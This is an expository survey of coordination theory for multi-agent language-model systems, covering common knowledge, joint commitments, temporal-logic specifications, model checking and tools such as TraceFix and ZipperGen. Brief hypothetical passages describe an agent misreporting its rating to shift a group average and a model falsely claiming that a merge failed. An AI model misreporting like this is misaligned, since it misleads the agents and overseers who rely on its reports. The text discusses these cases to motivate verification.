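Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack if no message gets through.

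General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. B realises that A would not attack without the acknowledgement, so B must wait for A to confirm receiving it. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge about the plan, but the general who sent the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

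No exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose a protocol guaranteed that the generals always attack together or not at all, and that the smallest number of deliveries after which they ever attack is k. If the enemy had captured the messenger carrying the last of those k messages, and any later messengers, the general who sent that message would have seen exactly the same things and would still have attacked. The other general would then also have to attack, after only k − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of k. And k can't be zero, because the generals do not attack if no message gets through. Therefore, only protocols in which nobody ever attacks meet the guarantee.

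Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge. If a protocol is correct, a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. This is true whenever they attack, so each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack. They then prove that if any message may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, generals who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. They would not have common knowledge of a plan to attack without messages, so sending messages cannot create it.

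Even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, unless it keeps both from ever attacking. The generals can still succeed with high probability. If A always attacks at dawn and sends ten messengers, each with an independent one-in-two chance of getting through, B fails to hear of the plan less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

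Consensus protocols can guarantee more under partial synchrony because losses there eventually stop.

### What practical protocols attain

Reliable delivery is still not enough for common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. Suppose reviewer 1 sends reviewer 2 a message that arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both know this. One second after sending it, reviewer 1 knows that reviewer 2 has the message. Reviewer 2 can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait one second after receiving it to know that reviewer 1 knows. Reviewer 1 has to allow for the latest possible arrival, so it can't know that reviewer 2 has reached this point until two seconds after sending. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the reviewers never reach common knowledge.

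With a shared clock, the message could include the words "sent at 10:00:00", and its sending would be common knowledge one second later. But real clocks and networks are always somewhat imprecise. Halpern and Moses prove that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in a system with such imprecision, and they note that the same holds for people. They therefore define weaker forms of common knowledge, in which the agents may learn the fact at different moments.

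| Form | When the agents know the fact | What is enough to attain it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | A known limit on delay and one shared clock | Simultaneous action |
| ε-common knowledge | Within a period of length ε | Broadcasts that reach all agents within ε of one another | Actions at most ε apart |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When their own clocks show a stated time | Known limits on delay and on the difference between clocks | Action at a stated clock time or at the end of a numbered round |
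| Eventual common knowledge | Each at some point in the run | Broadcasts that eventually reach every agent | Action that every agent takes sooner or later |

In every form, the agents know both the fact and that the group is in this state of knowledge, in the sense of "know" given in the second column. Messages that are certain to arrive but may take any length of time can create eventual common knowledge but not ε-common knowledge, however large ε is.

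Eventual common knowledge corresponds to ordinary consensus. Agreement and termination together ensure that once one correct agent decides on a value, every other correct agent will eventually decide on it too. The precise definition needs a small adjustment because faulty agents don't have to do so. When an agent running a proven protocol decides, it therefore learns that the other correct agents will eventually decide on the same value, unlike the four reviewers who happened to reach the same verdict separately. Prompted language models don't have this assurance. The groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to reach consensus even without faulty agents, so an agent in one of them could not know, in this sense, that the others would end on its number.

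The difference in timing can still cause harm. Halpern and Moses describe databases that record a transaction at several sites, where for a short time only some sites include it. An agent that acts during this period as if everyone already knew may act inconsistently with the others. However, agents can safely treat a fact as common knowledge if nothing they will ever observe could contradict this assumption, for example when a protocol works in rounds and never delivers a message in the wrong round.

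### Why a convoy needs more than shared intentions

Knowing what the others have decided does not oblige an agent to do anything for them. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with two drivers, A and B. A leads B home until B recognises the way. Each intends this and knows that the other does too.

If A then realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from speeding away without a signal. If B recognises a street, it can turn off without telling A. The arrangement can also fail if B stops with engine trouble, because A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this misunderstanding and be afraid to stop.

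What the drivers lack is a *joint persistent goal*. The definition covers two agents, x and y, a goal p, and a reason q for having the goal. It uses *mutual belief*, which has the same endless levels as common knowledge but may be false. It also uses a *weak goal*. Agent x has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
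- x believes that p can never become true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

Two agents have p as a joint persistent goal, relative to q, if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true. Otherwise there would be nothing left to do.
2. They mutually believe that both want p to become true eventually.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this continues until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

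The third condition uses the weak goal because an agent can't keep pursuing a goal it believes is impossible. If the condition required both agents to keep wanting p until they mutually believed it was impossible, it would be violated as soon as one agent privately discovered that p was impossible. The weak goal allows for such a discovery by replacing the duty to pursue p with a duty to report. Levesque and colleagues prove that this duty lasts until the agents reach mutual belief.

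The definition treats a pointless goal differently. If x privately learns that q no longer holds, it has no duty to say so under any of the three forms of weak goal. As long as x still thinks p is possible, it must even keep pursuing p, because only mutual belief that q has failed ends the commitment. A designer who wants agents to report pointless goals has to add a fourth form of weak goal.

### A reviewer who learns that the merge is impossible

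Suppose reviewers 1 and 3 have a joint persistent goal of getting the change merged, because users need the fix. Reviewer 3 then learns from a private message that the maintainers have permanently closed the part of the project the change was meant for.

Reviewer 3 now believes the merge can never happen and stops pursuing it. The joint persistent goal then no longer exists, because the two reviewers don't both want the merge. But the third condition still applies, so reviewer 3 must try to establish mutual belief that the merge is impossible. Until it succeeds, reviewer 1 has to keep working towards the merge, even if it suspects reviewer 3 has given up. Levesque and colleagues consider this reasonable because reviewer 1 can count on reviewer 3 to tell it if the work is futile. If both were free to stop whenever they had doubts, a false suspicion could end a project that was going well.

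Plain consensus demands much less of reviewer 3.

| Situation | Plain consensus | Joint persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 3 learns of the problem before deciding | It must follow the protocol and may have to decide "merge" with the others | It must try to make the problem mutually believed |
| It learns of the problem after everyone has decided "merge" | It has no further duty | It has the same duty to report |
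| It says nothing, and reviewer 1 works on for a week | The specification is met | Reviewer 3 has broken its commitment |

A designer could extend a consensus protocol with a rule that agents must pass on such news. The theory of joint goals justifies the rule and determines how long it applies.

Its main weakness is that it assumes agents can always reach the mutual belief they need. The two generals problem shows that they cannot when messages may get lost. Reviewer 3 could send its report and receive an acknowledgement, but the agent that sent the acknowledgement would not know whether it had arrived. Real agents would have to settle for less, for instance by treating one acknowledgement as sufficient. Levesque and colleagues mention another option, building an expiry date into the reason q. This fits with the result of Halpern and Moses, because agents with a shared clock need no messages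 to know that the deadline has passed.

The theory also assumes that an agent never changes its mind once it believes a goal is impossible. Language models may be less steady. Gong and colleagues found that a single wrong draft can make them abandon a correct answer. Similarly, a reviewer that had correctly found the merge impossible might read a confidently worded plan for it and resume work without reporting the problem.

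### From one agent's problem to a joint decision

Levesque and colleagues describe what a joint commitment is, but not how a group acquires one. *Formalizing Collaborative Decision-making and Practical Reasoning in Multi-agent Systems* (Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman, 2002) covers the whole process in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical starting-point | An agent intends to bring something about and recognises a potential for cooperation | Reviewer 1 wants a security hole closed by Friday but has no permission to merge a fix alone |
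| Group generation | The agent brings others to share its intention, and a group with a joint commitment forms | Reviewer 1 persuades reviewers 2, 3 and 4 that the hole must be closed |
| Social practical reasoning | Each member works out what the group should do | Reviewer 2 favours a small patch and reviewer 3 a rewrite |
| Negotiation | The members try to agree on one action | They settle on the small patch |

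The group commits to a goal in the second stage and to an action in the fourth. Ordinary consensus covers only the choice of action, and starts with a group that already has a question to answer.

There is potential for cooperation if an agent believes that it can influence another to adopt its intention and that the two have, or could form, a social relationship. To recognise this potential, the agent must also depend on the other. It may be unable or unwilling to reach the goal alone, or its role or another agent may lead it to cooperate.

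The model expresses all this in a logic that attaches a time to every statement and has separate operators for five attitudes:

- *Beliefs* must be consistent. They include everything that follows logically from them, which no real agent can manage.
- *Desires* may conflict with one another and may be impossible to fulfil.
- *Goals* must be consistent, and an agent can't have a goal that it believes to be false at the time in question.
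- *Intentions* obey the same restrictions and also commit the agent to finding a way to fulfil them. An agent may intend something that was never its own goal, for instance because a superior requires it.
- *Preferences* compare two outcomes. To decide whether reviewer 2 prefers the patch to the rewrite, the logic looks at the situations closest to the present one in which the group does only one of the two, and asks which reviewer 2 values more.

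Panzarasa and colleagues deliberately include no joint preferences. The members keep their own preferences, and negotiation has to produce an agreement despite the differences.

### The condition for a joint decision

In this model, a group has a *joint intention* to bring about φ if every member intends φ, every member intends that all the members intend φ, and the group mutually believes both of these things. The second requirement excludes rivals, such as two scientists who both intend to discover the cause of a disease, and both know this, but each hope that the other gives up.

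A joint intention can still collapse as soon as one member leaves. A *joint commitment* to make φ true at a later time t is more stable, and has five conditions:

1. The group mutually believes that φ will be true at t.
2. The group has a joint intention that φ be true at t.
3. Each member has a social commitment to the group to fulfil this intention.
4. The group mutually believes that each member has this social commitment.
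5. The joint intention will last until the group mutually believes either that φ will not be true at t, or that some member has lost its motivation to belong to the group and has dropped its commitment. The group mutually believes this too.

The negotiation succeeds, and the group has made a joint decision, when the members have agreed on an action and have a joint intention and a joint commitment to carry it out.

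The third condition is the main addition to Levesque and colleagues' theory. Panzarasa and colleagues object that the earlier definition specifies when agents may stop but does not explain why they should be bound to each other. In their view, a social commitment gives the group a right to control what its members do. The fifth condition, however, makes it easier to leave, because a member that acquires an incompatible intention can withdraw, provided the group comes to mutually believe that it has done so.

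The first condition seems too strict for many real decisions. If the reviewers think the small patch has an even chance of closing the hole by Friday, they don't believe it will, so they can't be jointly committed to closing it by then. They could still commit to merging the patch. The conditions also don't cover how members came to have their intentions. The model includes authority, willingness to help, trust, persuasion and threats as ways for one agent to influence another, so a reviewer that gives in to a threat can be as committed as one that was persuaded.

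### Room for failure

A consensus specification with termination requires every correct agent to eventually decide. Panzarasa and colleagues do not guarantee a decision, because their agents take part only if they choose to. The group may also fail to decide because a member adopts an intention that conflicts with the group's, or because the problem is unsolvable.

The model therefore describes what agents *attempt*, with a fallback aim for each attempt. Reviewer 1 first tries to make reviewer 2 share its intention to close the hole. If this fails, it tries at least to make reviewer 2 believe that reviewer 1 has the intention. When it later tries to create a joint intention, its fallback is a mutual belief that reviewer 1 wants one. The model never returns to an earlier stage, although Panzarasa and colleagues acknowledge that a real group may reconsider its options if negotiation fails.

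The model also separates deciding from acting. The model ends with the commitment, so a group has made a joint decision even if events prevent it from carrying the decision out or it later changes its mind. Consensus also separates the two, since the reviewers' "merge" is a decision whether or not the merge succeeds. But a consensus decision is final, so the reviewers cannot later change their minds.

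### Commitments that others can check

A joint persistent goal depends on what agents believe and want, but a maintainer who reads the log sees only the messages they sent. The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others object that nobody can check such mental states from outside. The problem is worst when the agents come from different companies, because one company can't inspect the other's agent to see whether it sincerely intended to keep an agreement. Levesque and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that their account gives no criteria for avoiding deception or recognising a true commitment.

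In *Modeling Multiagent Systems with CASL*, Shapiro and Lespérance model agents that negotiate telephone connections for their users. In CASL, an agent can inform another only of what it knows to be true, so the recipient can rely on every message it can decode. This strong assumption simplifies proofs about the system, but the guarantee no longer holds if an agent can send a false message.

The objection applies more to some uses of these logics than to others. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), distinguish languages that an agent reasons in from languages that a designer uses to describe and verify the agent. Knowledge as Halpern and Moses define it belongs to the designer's language. Unlike goals and intentions, it is defined entirely by the agent's history and the possible runs, so a designer who has both can work out what the agent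 knows without looking inside it.

The alternative is to specify a *social commitment*, a public obligation that other agents can track through messages and events. It has four parts:

> C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. For the reviewer who learns that a merge is impossible, the parts could be:

- *Debtor*: reviewer 3.
- *Creditor*: the other three reviewers.
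- *Condition*: the server notifies reviewer 3 that the merge can't be carried out.
- *Result*: reviewer 3 forwards the notice to the others within ten minutes.

Suppose reviewer 3 accepts this commitment at 10:00 and the server's notice arrives at 10:20. If reviewer 3 has forwarded nothing by 10:30, the log is enough to prove that it broke the commitment, whatever it believed or intended. The deadline makes the commitment a safety property. If no notice ever arrives, reviewer 3 doesn't have to forward anything.

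This form covers less than a joint persistent goal. If Reviewer 3 worked out from the code alone that the merge can't succeed, a joint persistent goal would require it to tell the others, but the commitment above would not, because no event in the log would show this. Panzarasa and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their social commitments name a committed agent, the group to which it is committed and an action, which correspond to debtor, creditor and result. However, their model adds mutual beliefs, which are as hard to observe as any other mental state.

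These theories predate language-model agents, but their definitions have consequences for them. If a model might write "the merge has failed" when it hasn't, a reader of that sentence knows, in the sense of Halpern and Moses, only that the model wrote it. A notice signed by the server can let the reader know that the merge has failed, provided that the server never issues a false notice and nobody can forge its signature. A joint persistent goal requires attitudes that last until there is mutual belief, and a model's statement that it is committed doesn't show that it has them. A social commitment requires only that the model's messages and actions be recognisable. Because models don't reliably write messages in the expected form, a designer can have them accept commitments by choosing from a fixed list, and let ordinary code record the deadlines and forward the server's notices.

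## Languages for writing and checking the requirements

If a designer writes the requirements in a formal language, software can search for violations before anyone runs the system, whereas a log can prove that an agent broke a commitment only afterwards. No single language suits every requirement on the four reviewers, as the table shows.

| Requirement | What would show a violation | Suitable language |
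|---|---|---|
| No two correct reviewers decide differently | A finite piece of one run | Linear temporal logic, TLA+ |
| Every correct reviewer eventually decides | One endless run | Linear temporal logic, TLA+ |
| No single reviewer can force a merge | A strategy with which one reviewer always gets a merge | Alternating-time temporal logic |
| Each verdict is possible | The whole set of runs, none of which ends in that verdict | Branching-time logic |
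| No reviewer gains by misreporting | Two runs side by side | A logic for hyperproperties |
| The group decides within five rounds with a probability of at least 99 per cent | The probabilities of all the runs | Probabilistic temporal logic |

### Agreement and termination in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* treats a run as a sequence of states. It adds two symbols to ordinary logic: □ means "now and in every later state", and ◇ means "now or in some later state". Let dᵢ stand for reviewer i's decision in the current state, which is ⊥ until it decides. The three basic requirements become:

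> Agreement: □ (for all i and j in C: dᵢ = dⱼ, or dᵢ = ⊥, or dⱼ = ⊥)
>
> Termination: for all i in C: ◇ (dᵢ ≠ ⊥)
>
> Validity: for every verdict v, if pᵢ = v for all i in C, then □ (for all i in C: dᵢ is v or ⊥)

Agreement is an invariant, like the limit on a shared budget. Termination is an *eventuality*, a condition that some state must satisfy sooner or later. The symbols can also be combined. ◇□ timely means that from some moment on, every message arrives on time, so termination under partial synchrony is:

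> If ◇□ timely, then for all i in C: ◇ (dᵢ ≠ ⊥)

TLA+, a language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, uses the same logic to describe both the requirements and the protocol. A formula for each kind of step relates the variables before the step to those after it, which carry a prime (′). Take a simplified group with no faults and two verdicts, in which everyone sees all the votes at once:

> Vote(i): reviewer i has not voted, and voteᵢ′ is "merge" or "reject"
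>
> Decide(i): dᵢ = ⊥, at least two reviewers have voted for v, and dᵢ′ = v

A *model checker* is a program that searches the states such a system can reach. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, begins with the starting state, finds every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. It tests the invariants in each new state and keeps a record of how it got there. In this example it finds a violation of agreement after six steps:

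1. Reviewers 1 and 2 vote "merge".
2. Reviewers 3 and 4 vote "reject".
3. Reviewer 1 decides "merge", which has two votes.
4. Reviewer 3 decides "reject", which also has two votes.

This record is a *counterexample*, and it tells the designer what went wrong. If the designer raises the threshold to three votes, the system has 351 reachable states, and agreement holds in all of them. But TLC now reports a *deadlock*, a state in which no further step is possible, because nobody can decide after a two-to-two split. (The designer has to tell TLC that a state where everyone has decided is a proper ending, or it reports that as a deadlock too.)

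Suppose the designer adds a step that clears the votes after a split. The deadlock disappears, but the reviewers could now split and vote again forever. TLC finds this violation of termination by searching for a loop, a path that returns to an earlier state while some reviewer remains undecided. Specifications usually include a *fairness* assumption, that a step which stays possible eventually happens, because otherwise any system could violate termination by stopping. Fairness doesn't rule out this loop, because the reviewers never stop voting.

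The search is exhaustive, but it covers only the model the designer wrote, which here has four reviewers and two verdicts, so the result does not establish anything about a group of five.

### What the reviewers can force

A run that ends in a merge does not show whether any reviewer could have brought it about alone. *Alternating-time temporal logic* can express this kind of power. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in A have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Two natural requirements are:

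> No single reviewer can force a merge: for every reviewer i, not ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ ◇ merged
>
> Any three can: for every set A of three reviewers, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ merged

If a change is merged as soon as three of the four reviewers vote for it, both requirements hold. The same logic can express the power to block a merge, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ □ not merged.

| Votes needed | Smallest group that can force a merge | Smallest group that can block one |
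|---|---|---|
| Two | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
| Three | Three reviewers | Two reviewers |
| Four | Four reviewers | One reviewer |

"Everyone else" includes the network. If it may lose messages for ever, no three reviewers can force a merge, and the second requirement fails.

These formulas concern only which strategies exist, and agents may not find them. The groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to agree even without faulty agents, although a trivial rule would have forced agreement. A reviewer who always persuades the others still can't force a merge in this sense, because the others could have voted differently. The usual form of the logic also assumes that agents see the whole state when they choose. If agents in a group see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a formula holds.

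### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose three reviewers privately rate the risk of a change at 4, 5 and 6, and the group adopts the average of the ratings they report. If they all report honestly, the result is 5. If the third reviewer reports 9 instead, the average is 6, which is the result it wanted. The log contains only the reports 4, 5 and 9 and a correctly calculated average, so the problem is visible only when this run is compared with the one in which the third reviewer was honest.

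The requirement that no reviewer gains by misreporting therefore has to mention two runs:

> For all runs r and r′, if reviewer i reports its true view in r, and the other reviewers' true views and reports are the same in both runs, then reviewer i likes the outcome of r at least as much as the outcome of r′.

The median meets this requirement if reviewers prefer results closer to their own view. With reports of 4, 5 and 9, the median is still 5, and the third reviewer can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from their own view.

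A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on a set of runs as a whole, whereas a property as Alpern and Schneider defined it applies to each run separately. Anonymity is a hyperproperty because it requires two runs to have the same result if they differ only in which agent holds which view. The requirement of Fischer and colleagues that each value be the outcome of some run is also a hyperproperty. A group that always rejects violates it, although no single run shows this. Branching-time logic, which describes all the possible continuations of a state, can express this requirement as E◇ merge, meaning that some continuation leads to a merge.

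To check a requirement that compares two runs, a model checker can run two copies of the system side by side and test an ordinary invariant on the pair. The checker may then have to examine many more states, because a system with 351 states has up to 123,201 pairs. The comparison also assumes that the outcome depends only on the reports. When language models discuss the reports, the same reports can lead to different outcomes, so the designer has to compare average gains, which requires probabilities.

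### Requirements with probabilities

Return to the reviewers who clear their votes after a split, and suppose that each now votes by tossing a fair coin. At least three votes match in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes, so a round fails with probability 3/8. The chance that five rounds all fail is (3/8)⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. In a probabilistic temporal logic, the following requirement therefore holds:

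> P ≥ 0.99 [the group decides within five rounds]

The group would fail with a limit of four rounds, because all four rounds fail about 2 per cent of the time. It also satisfies termination with probability 1, but not the plain formula for termination. A probabilistic model checker performs such calculations on larger systems. Where a faulty agent or the network has a choice, the checker can assume the choice that makes the requirement hardest to meet.

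For language models, the probabilities given to the model checker have to come from tests. If a group completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That bound applies only to the models, prompts and kinds of task tested. The model checker may therefore be doing an exact calculation on rough estimates.

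### From an outcome to a negotiation

In *stepwise refinement*, a designer starts with a specification that describes only the outcome, then adds detail in stages until it describes the whole protocol. At each stage, the designer proves that the new version allows no visible behavior that the previous one excluded.

Smith and Winter's *Incremental Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Object-Z* adapts this method to agents that make decisions and negotiate. In Object-Z, a designer describes each kind of agent by its variables, their starting values and the operations that change them. Its standard refinement rules don't suit agents well. They don't let the designer restrict when an operation can happen, but adding a decision procedure does restrict this. They also require one detailed operation for each abstract one, so the designer can't expand an operation into the messages of a negotiation.

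Smith and Winter therefore borrow more permissive rules from another formalism. The designer first chooses which variables count as visible. The new version may then restrict operations and add invisible steps, under four conditions:

- *Start*: it begins in a state that matches a possible beginning of the old version.
- *Visible steps*: every visible change matches one that the old version allowed.
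- *Stopping*: it can come to a halt only where the old version could.
- *Endless invisible steps*: it can continue for ever without a visible change only where the old version could.

To apply these conditions to the reviewers, suppose the old version has only one kind of step, in which an undecided reviewer adopts a verdict that matches any verdict already adopted. Only decisions are visible, not votes. With a threshold of two votes, the protocol breaks the condition on visible steps, because reviewer 3 can decide "reject" after reviewer 1 has decided "merge". With a threshold of three, it breaks the condition on stopping. If the group can then clear its votes, the protocol instead breaks the condition on endless invisible steps, as does a discussion that never reaches a decision.

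In Smith and Winter's example, agents move across a grid towards their individual tasks. On the way, an agent may find a task that needs several agents. The abstract version leaves open whether that agent takes charge of the shared task or continues to its own, and whether others come to help. The agents complete the shared task in a single joint operation, which can happen only when everyone involved has arrived. In the next version, an agent takes charge only if it expects at least as much reward per unit of time as from continuing to its own task. A further version adds a negotiation in which agents bid for a share of the reward.

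Refinement may remove choices, so it can break a requirement that depends on several runs. The reviewers' abstract specification allowed any verdict as long as everyone adopted the same one, so a group that always rejects is a correct refinement of it. The designer has to include validity from the start and check hyperproperties again after every stage.

### TraceFix: repairing protocols from counterexamples

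Few people can write TLA+, but language models can now do some of this work. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, had Claude Opus 4.6 design protocols for groups of three to seven agents and used TLC to find its mistakes. The method is a loop:

1. From a description of the task in plain English, the model lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels between agents with the kinds of message each may carry.
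2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary pseudocode, which software translates into TLA+.
3. TLC searches every possible order of events, with a limit on how many messages may wait in a channel (normally three).
4. If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and revises the steps. TLC then checks the new version.

Whenever an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for revisions, the PlusCal text contains both branches and TLC explores both. The proof therefore holds for any of the listed answers a language model might give.

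Xia and colleagues tried the loop on 48 tasks of their own, from software development to drug research. TLC accepted 30 protocols (62.5 per cent) at the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. The first attempt succeeded on 14 of 16 easy tasks but only 4 of 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, so the difficulty came from the messages. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs.

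One 97-step counterexample involved four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor writing a survey paper. The analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer asked one researcher for revisions, that researcher sent the analyst a second request, which went unread. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

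TLC checked that the agents could not deadlock, that no two agents held the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remained at the end. These are all safety properties. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out termination, because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft. They also did not check that agents reach the same decision, although a designer could add this as an invariant.

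The guarantee is also narrower for some hard tasks. When TLC ran out of time, the repair could lower the limit on waiting messages or simplify how agents retry failed steps. TLC then verified the simplified model, which may omit behaviour that the task needs. Xia and colleagues reran five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed at all three limits, and the fifth never finished within the 300 seconds allowed.

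### Verified protocols in use

Xia and colleagues then tested whether the verified protocols help when language models carry them out. They ran all 48 tasks in four set-ups, with two models, three levels of deliberately introduced faults and three repetitions, which makes 3,456 runs. The set-ups were:

- *Monitored*: each agent's prompt contains its verified steps, and software rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the protocol's list.
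- *Mediated*: a central program handles all messages and locks for the agents.
- *Prompts only*: the agents have the same tools and prompts based on the protocol, but no software checks their requests against the list.
- *Chat only*: the agents talk in a shared chat room, with no protocol, channels or locks.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. A livelock is a state in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

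| Set-up | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediated agents rarely got stuck but often left work unfinished, because the central program could not adapt when a tool failed. Deadlocks still occurred in the monitored set-up because the monitor checks whether a message is on the list, but not whether the agent sends it at the right point. If an agent skips a step, it is no longer following the protocol that TLC verified, so the proof no longer applies.

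With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated set-ups and by 30 to 36 in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing part of the loss. But the agents in the prompts-only set-up also had instructions based on that protocol, so their larger loss is stronger evidence that enforcing the protocol helps than that verifying it does.

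A smaller experiment isolates the effect of verification better because it changed only the protocol, which had either passed or failed TLC's check. It used the monitored set-up for 15 tasks. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 19 of 135 runs (14.1 per cent) with the verified protocols and 42 of 135 (31.1 per cent) with the others. The gap was largest when the researchers introduced faults, which fits the idea that repairs matter most for rare sequences of events. These proofs do not cover the quality of the agents' work.

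### ZipperGen: protocols that cannot deadlock

A designer can avoid having to search for deadlocks by using a language in which every valid protocol is free of them. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents such a language and ZipperGen, a system that runs it. A *message sequence chart* is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and arrows for the messages between them. The designer writes one program for the whole group of agents, and this program defines a set of charts. A step is either a message or an action by one agent, such as a call to a language model. The program specifies which agent controls each choice and each loop.

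ZipperGen turns this global program into a separate program for each agent, an operation called *projection*. Each agent's program keeps only the steps in which that agent takes part. Projection also adds messages from the agent that controls a choice or loop, telling the others involved what it has chosen. Suppose agent A tosses a coin repeatedly until it gets tails, and agent B must do one piece of work for each heads. B can't see the coin, so it needs these messages to know when to stop.

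The projected programs also fix the order in which each agent handles messages. In one of Bollig and colleagues' examples, a planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and, without waiting for the review, to an agent that carries it out. The reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator, and the agent sends it the result. If the orchestrator handled messages in order of arrival, it might take the result first and then be unable to complete the workflow as written. Its projected program makes it wait for the critique before handling the result.

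Bollig and colleagues prove that any partial run of the projected programs can continue to a complete one. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the argument. The result does not conflict with the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, because ZipperGen's proof assumes that there are no crashes. It also assumes that every loop ends. If a call to a language model never returned, the other agents would still be left waiting, and Bollig and colleagues leave this case to future work.

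Their main example is a medical diagnosis by two language models:

1. Both models receive the patient's notes and a possible diagnosis, such as sepsis. Each gives a verdict and a reason without seeing the other's.
2. The second model sends its verdict to the first, where ordinary code checks whether the two verdicts match.
3. If they differ, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again.
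4. The loop ends when the verdicts match or the group reaches its limit on rounds. The user receives the common verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

The proof guarantees that neither agent waits for a message that the other's program will never send. The round counter guarantees that the workflow ends if every call returns. If the models give the same verdict at the start, the user receives it, so the workflow also satisfies strong validity when neither agent is faulty. The program's structure shows that the first verdicts are independent in the sense that the models exchange no messages beforehand. But two copies of the same model could still make the same mistake, and one model could later persuade the other to abandon a correct diagnosis.

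An experiment in which language models wrote the workflows shows the same division between coordination and content. Six older models each had ten tries at distributing an arithmetic problem among three calculating agents. ZipperGen accepted 28 of the 60 workflows within eight attempts. All 28 ran to completion, but only 22 gave the right answer. The other six misapplied an instruction about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0, a mistake that no proof of deadlock freedom could have caught. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

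### Thirty properties without a system

Designers also need to know which properties to require. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a general list, which they published in October 2025. It covers systems in which a *host agent* takes a user's request, divides it into subtasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. Sixteen properties concern the host agent and fourteen concern the life of a single subtask. Most use branching-time logic, in which AG means "always, in every continuation" and AF means "eventually, in every continuation". For example:

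> Every request eventually receives a response: AG (request → AF response)
>
> The system calls an outside agent or tool only after validating it: AG (call → validated)

Allegrini and colleagues use a case study to explain how these properties would counter various attacks. They did not check the properties on a real system, and they do not report running a model checker. They leave extracting models automatically from existing code to future work.

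A check would have been useful because some of the properties conflict once a subtask fails permanently. For example, in a financial planner where one agent calculates the risk of an investment and another then makes the investment, the risk calculation could end in a permanent error.

- A subtask may start only when every subtask it depends on has completed, so the investment never starts.
- Another property requires every planned subtask to start eventually.
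- The host agent may respond to the user only after every subtask has started, so the user never gets a response, although every request must receive one.

So, taken literally, the list rules out any system where such a failure can happen, unless the host agent can replace its plan. A designer could fix this by letting the host agent respond once every subtask has started or become impossible.

Allegrini and colleagues describe the formula EF response as meaning that a response can always be reached, but it requires only that some run from the beginning reaches one. Their description matches the stronger formula AG EF response.

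Someone must apply the list to a model of a system before it can prove anything about messages. The list also assumes that the module that validates outside agents works correctly. The thirty properties require the risk calculation to finish before the investment starts, but none requires the calculation to be right.

### Specifications written by language models

In TraceFix, people chose the properties and a language model wrote the protocol. In work from September 2026, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, have language models write the specification itself. Their method, genRTEC, produces rules in a form of the *Event Calculus*, a logic in which events start and end periods during which a fact holds. In a committee vote, for instance, one rule could be:

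> If member V votes "aye" on motion M while voting on M is open, then V's recorded vote on M is "aye" from that moment.

Once an event makes a fact true, the fact stays true until another event ends it. Software applies the rules to a stream of agents' actions and works out, for example, when the chair may close the ballot. It monitors actual runs, whereas TLC searches all possible ones.

The prompts explain the rule language with a few examples, list the actions agents can take, and then describe each part of the protocol in English. Kouvaras and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation, and on four other applications. They compared the periods produced by the generated rules with those produced by handwritten rules. In each of the six applications with data, at least one model scored perfectly or almost perfectly.

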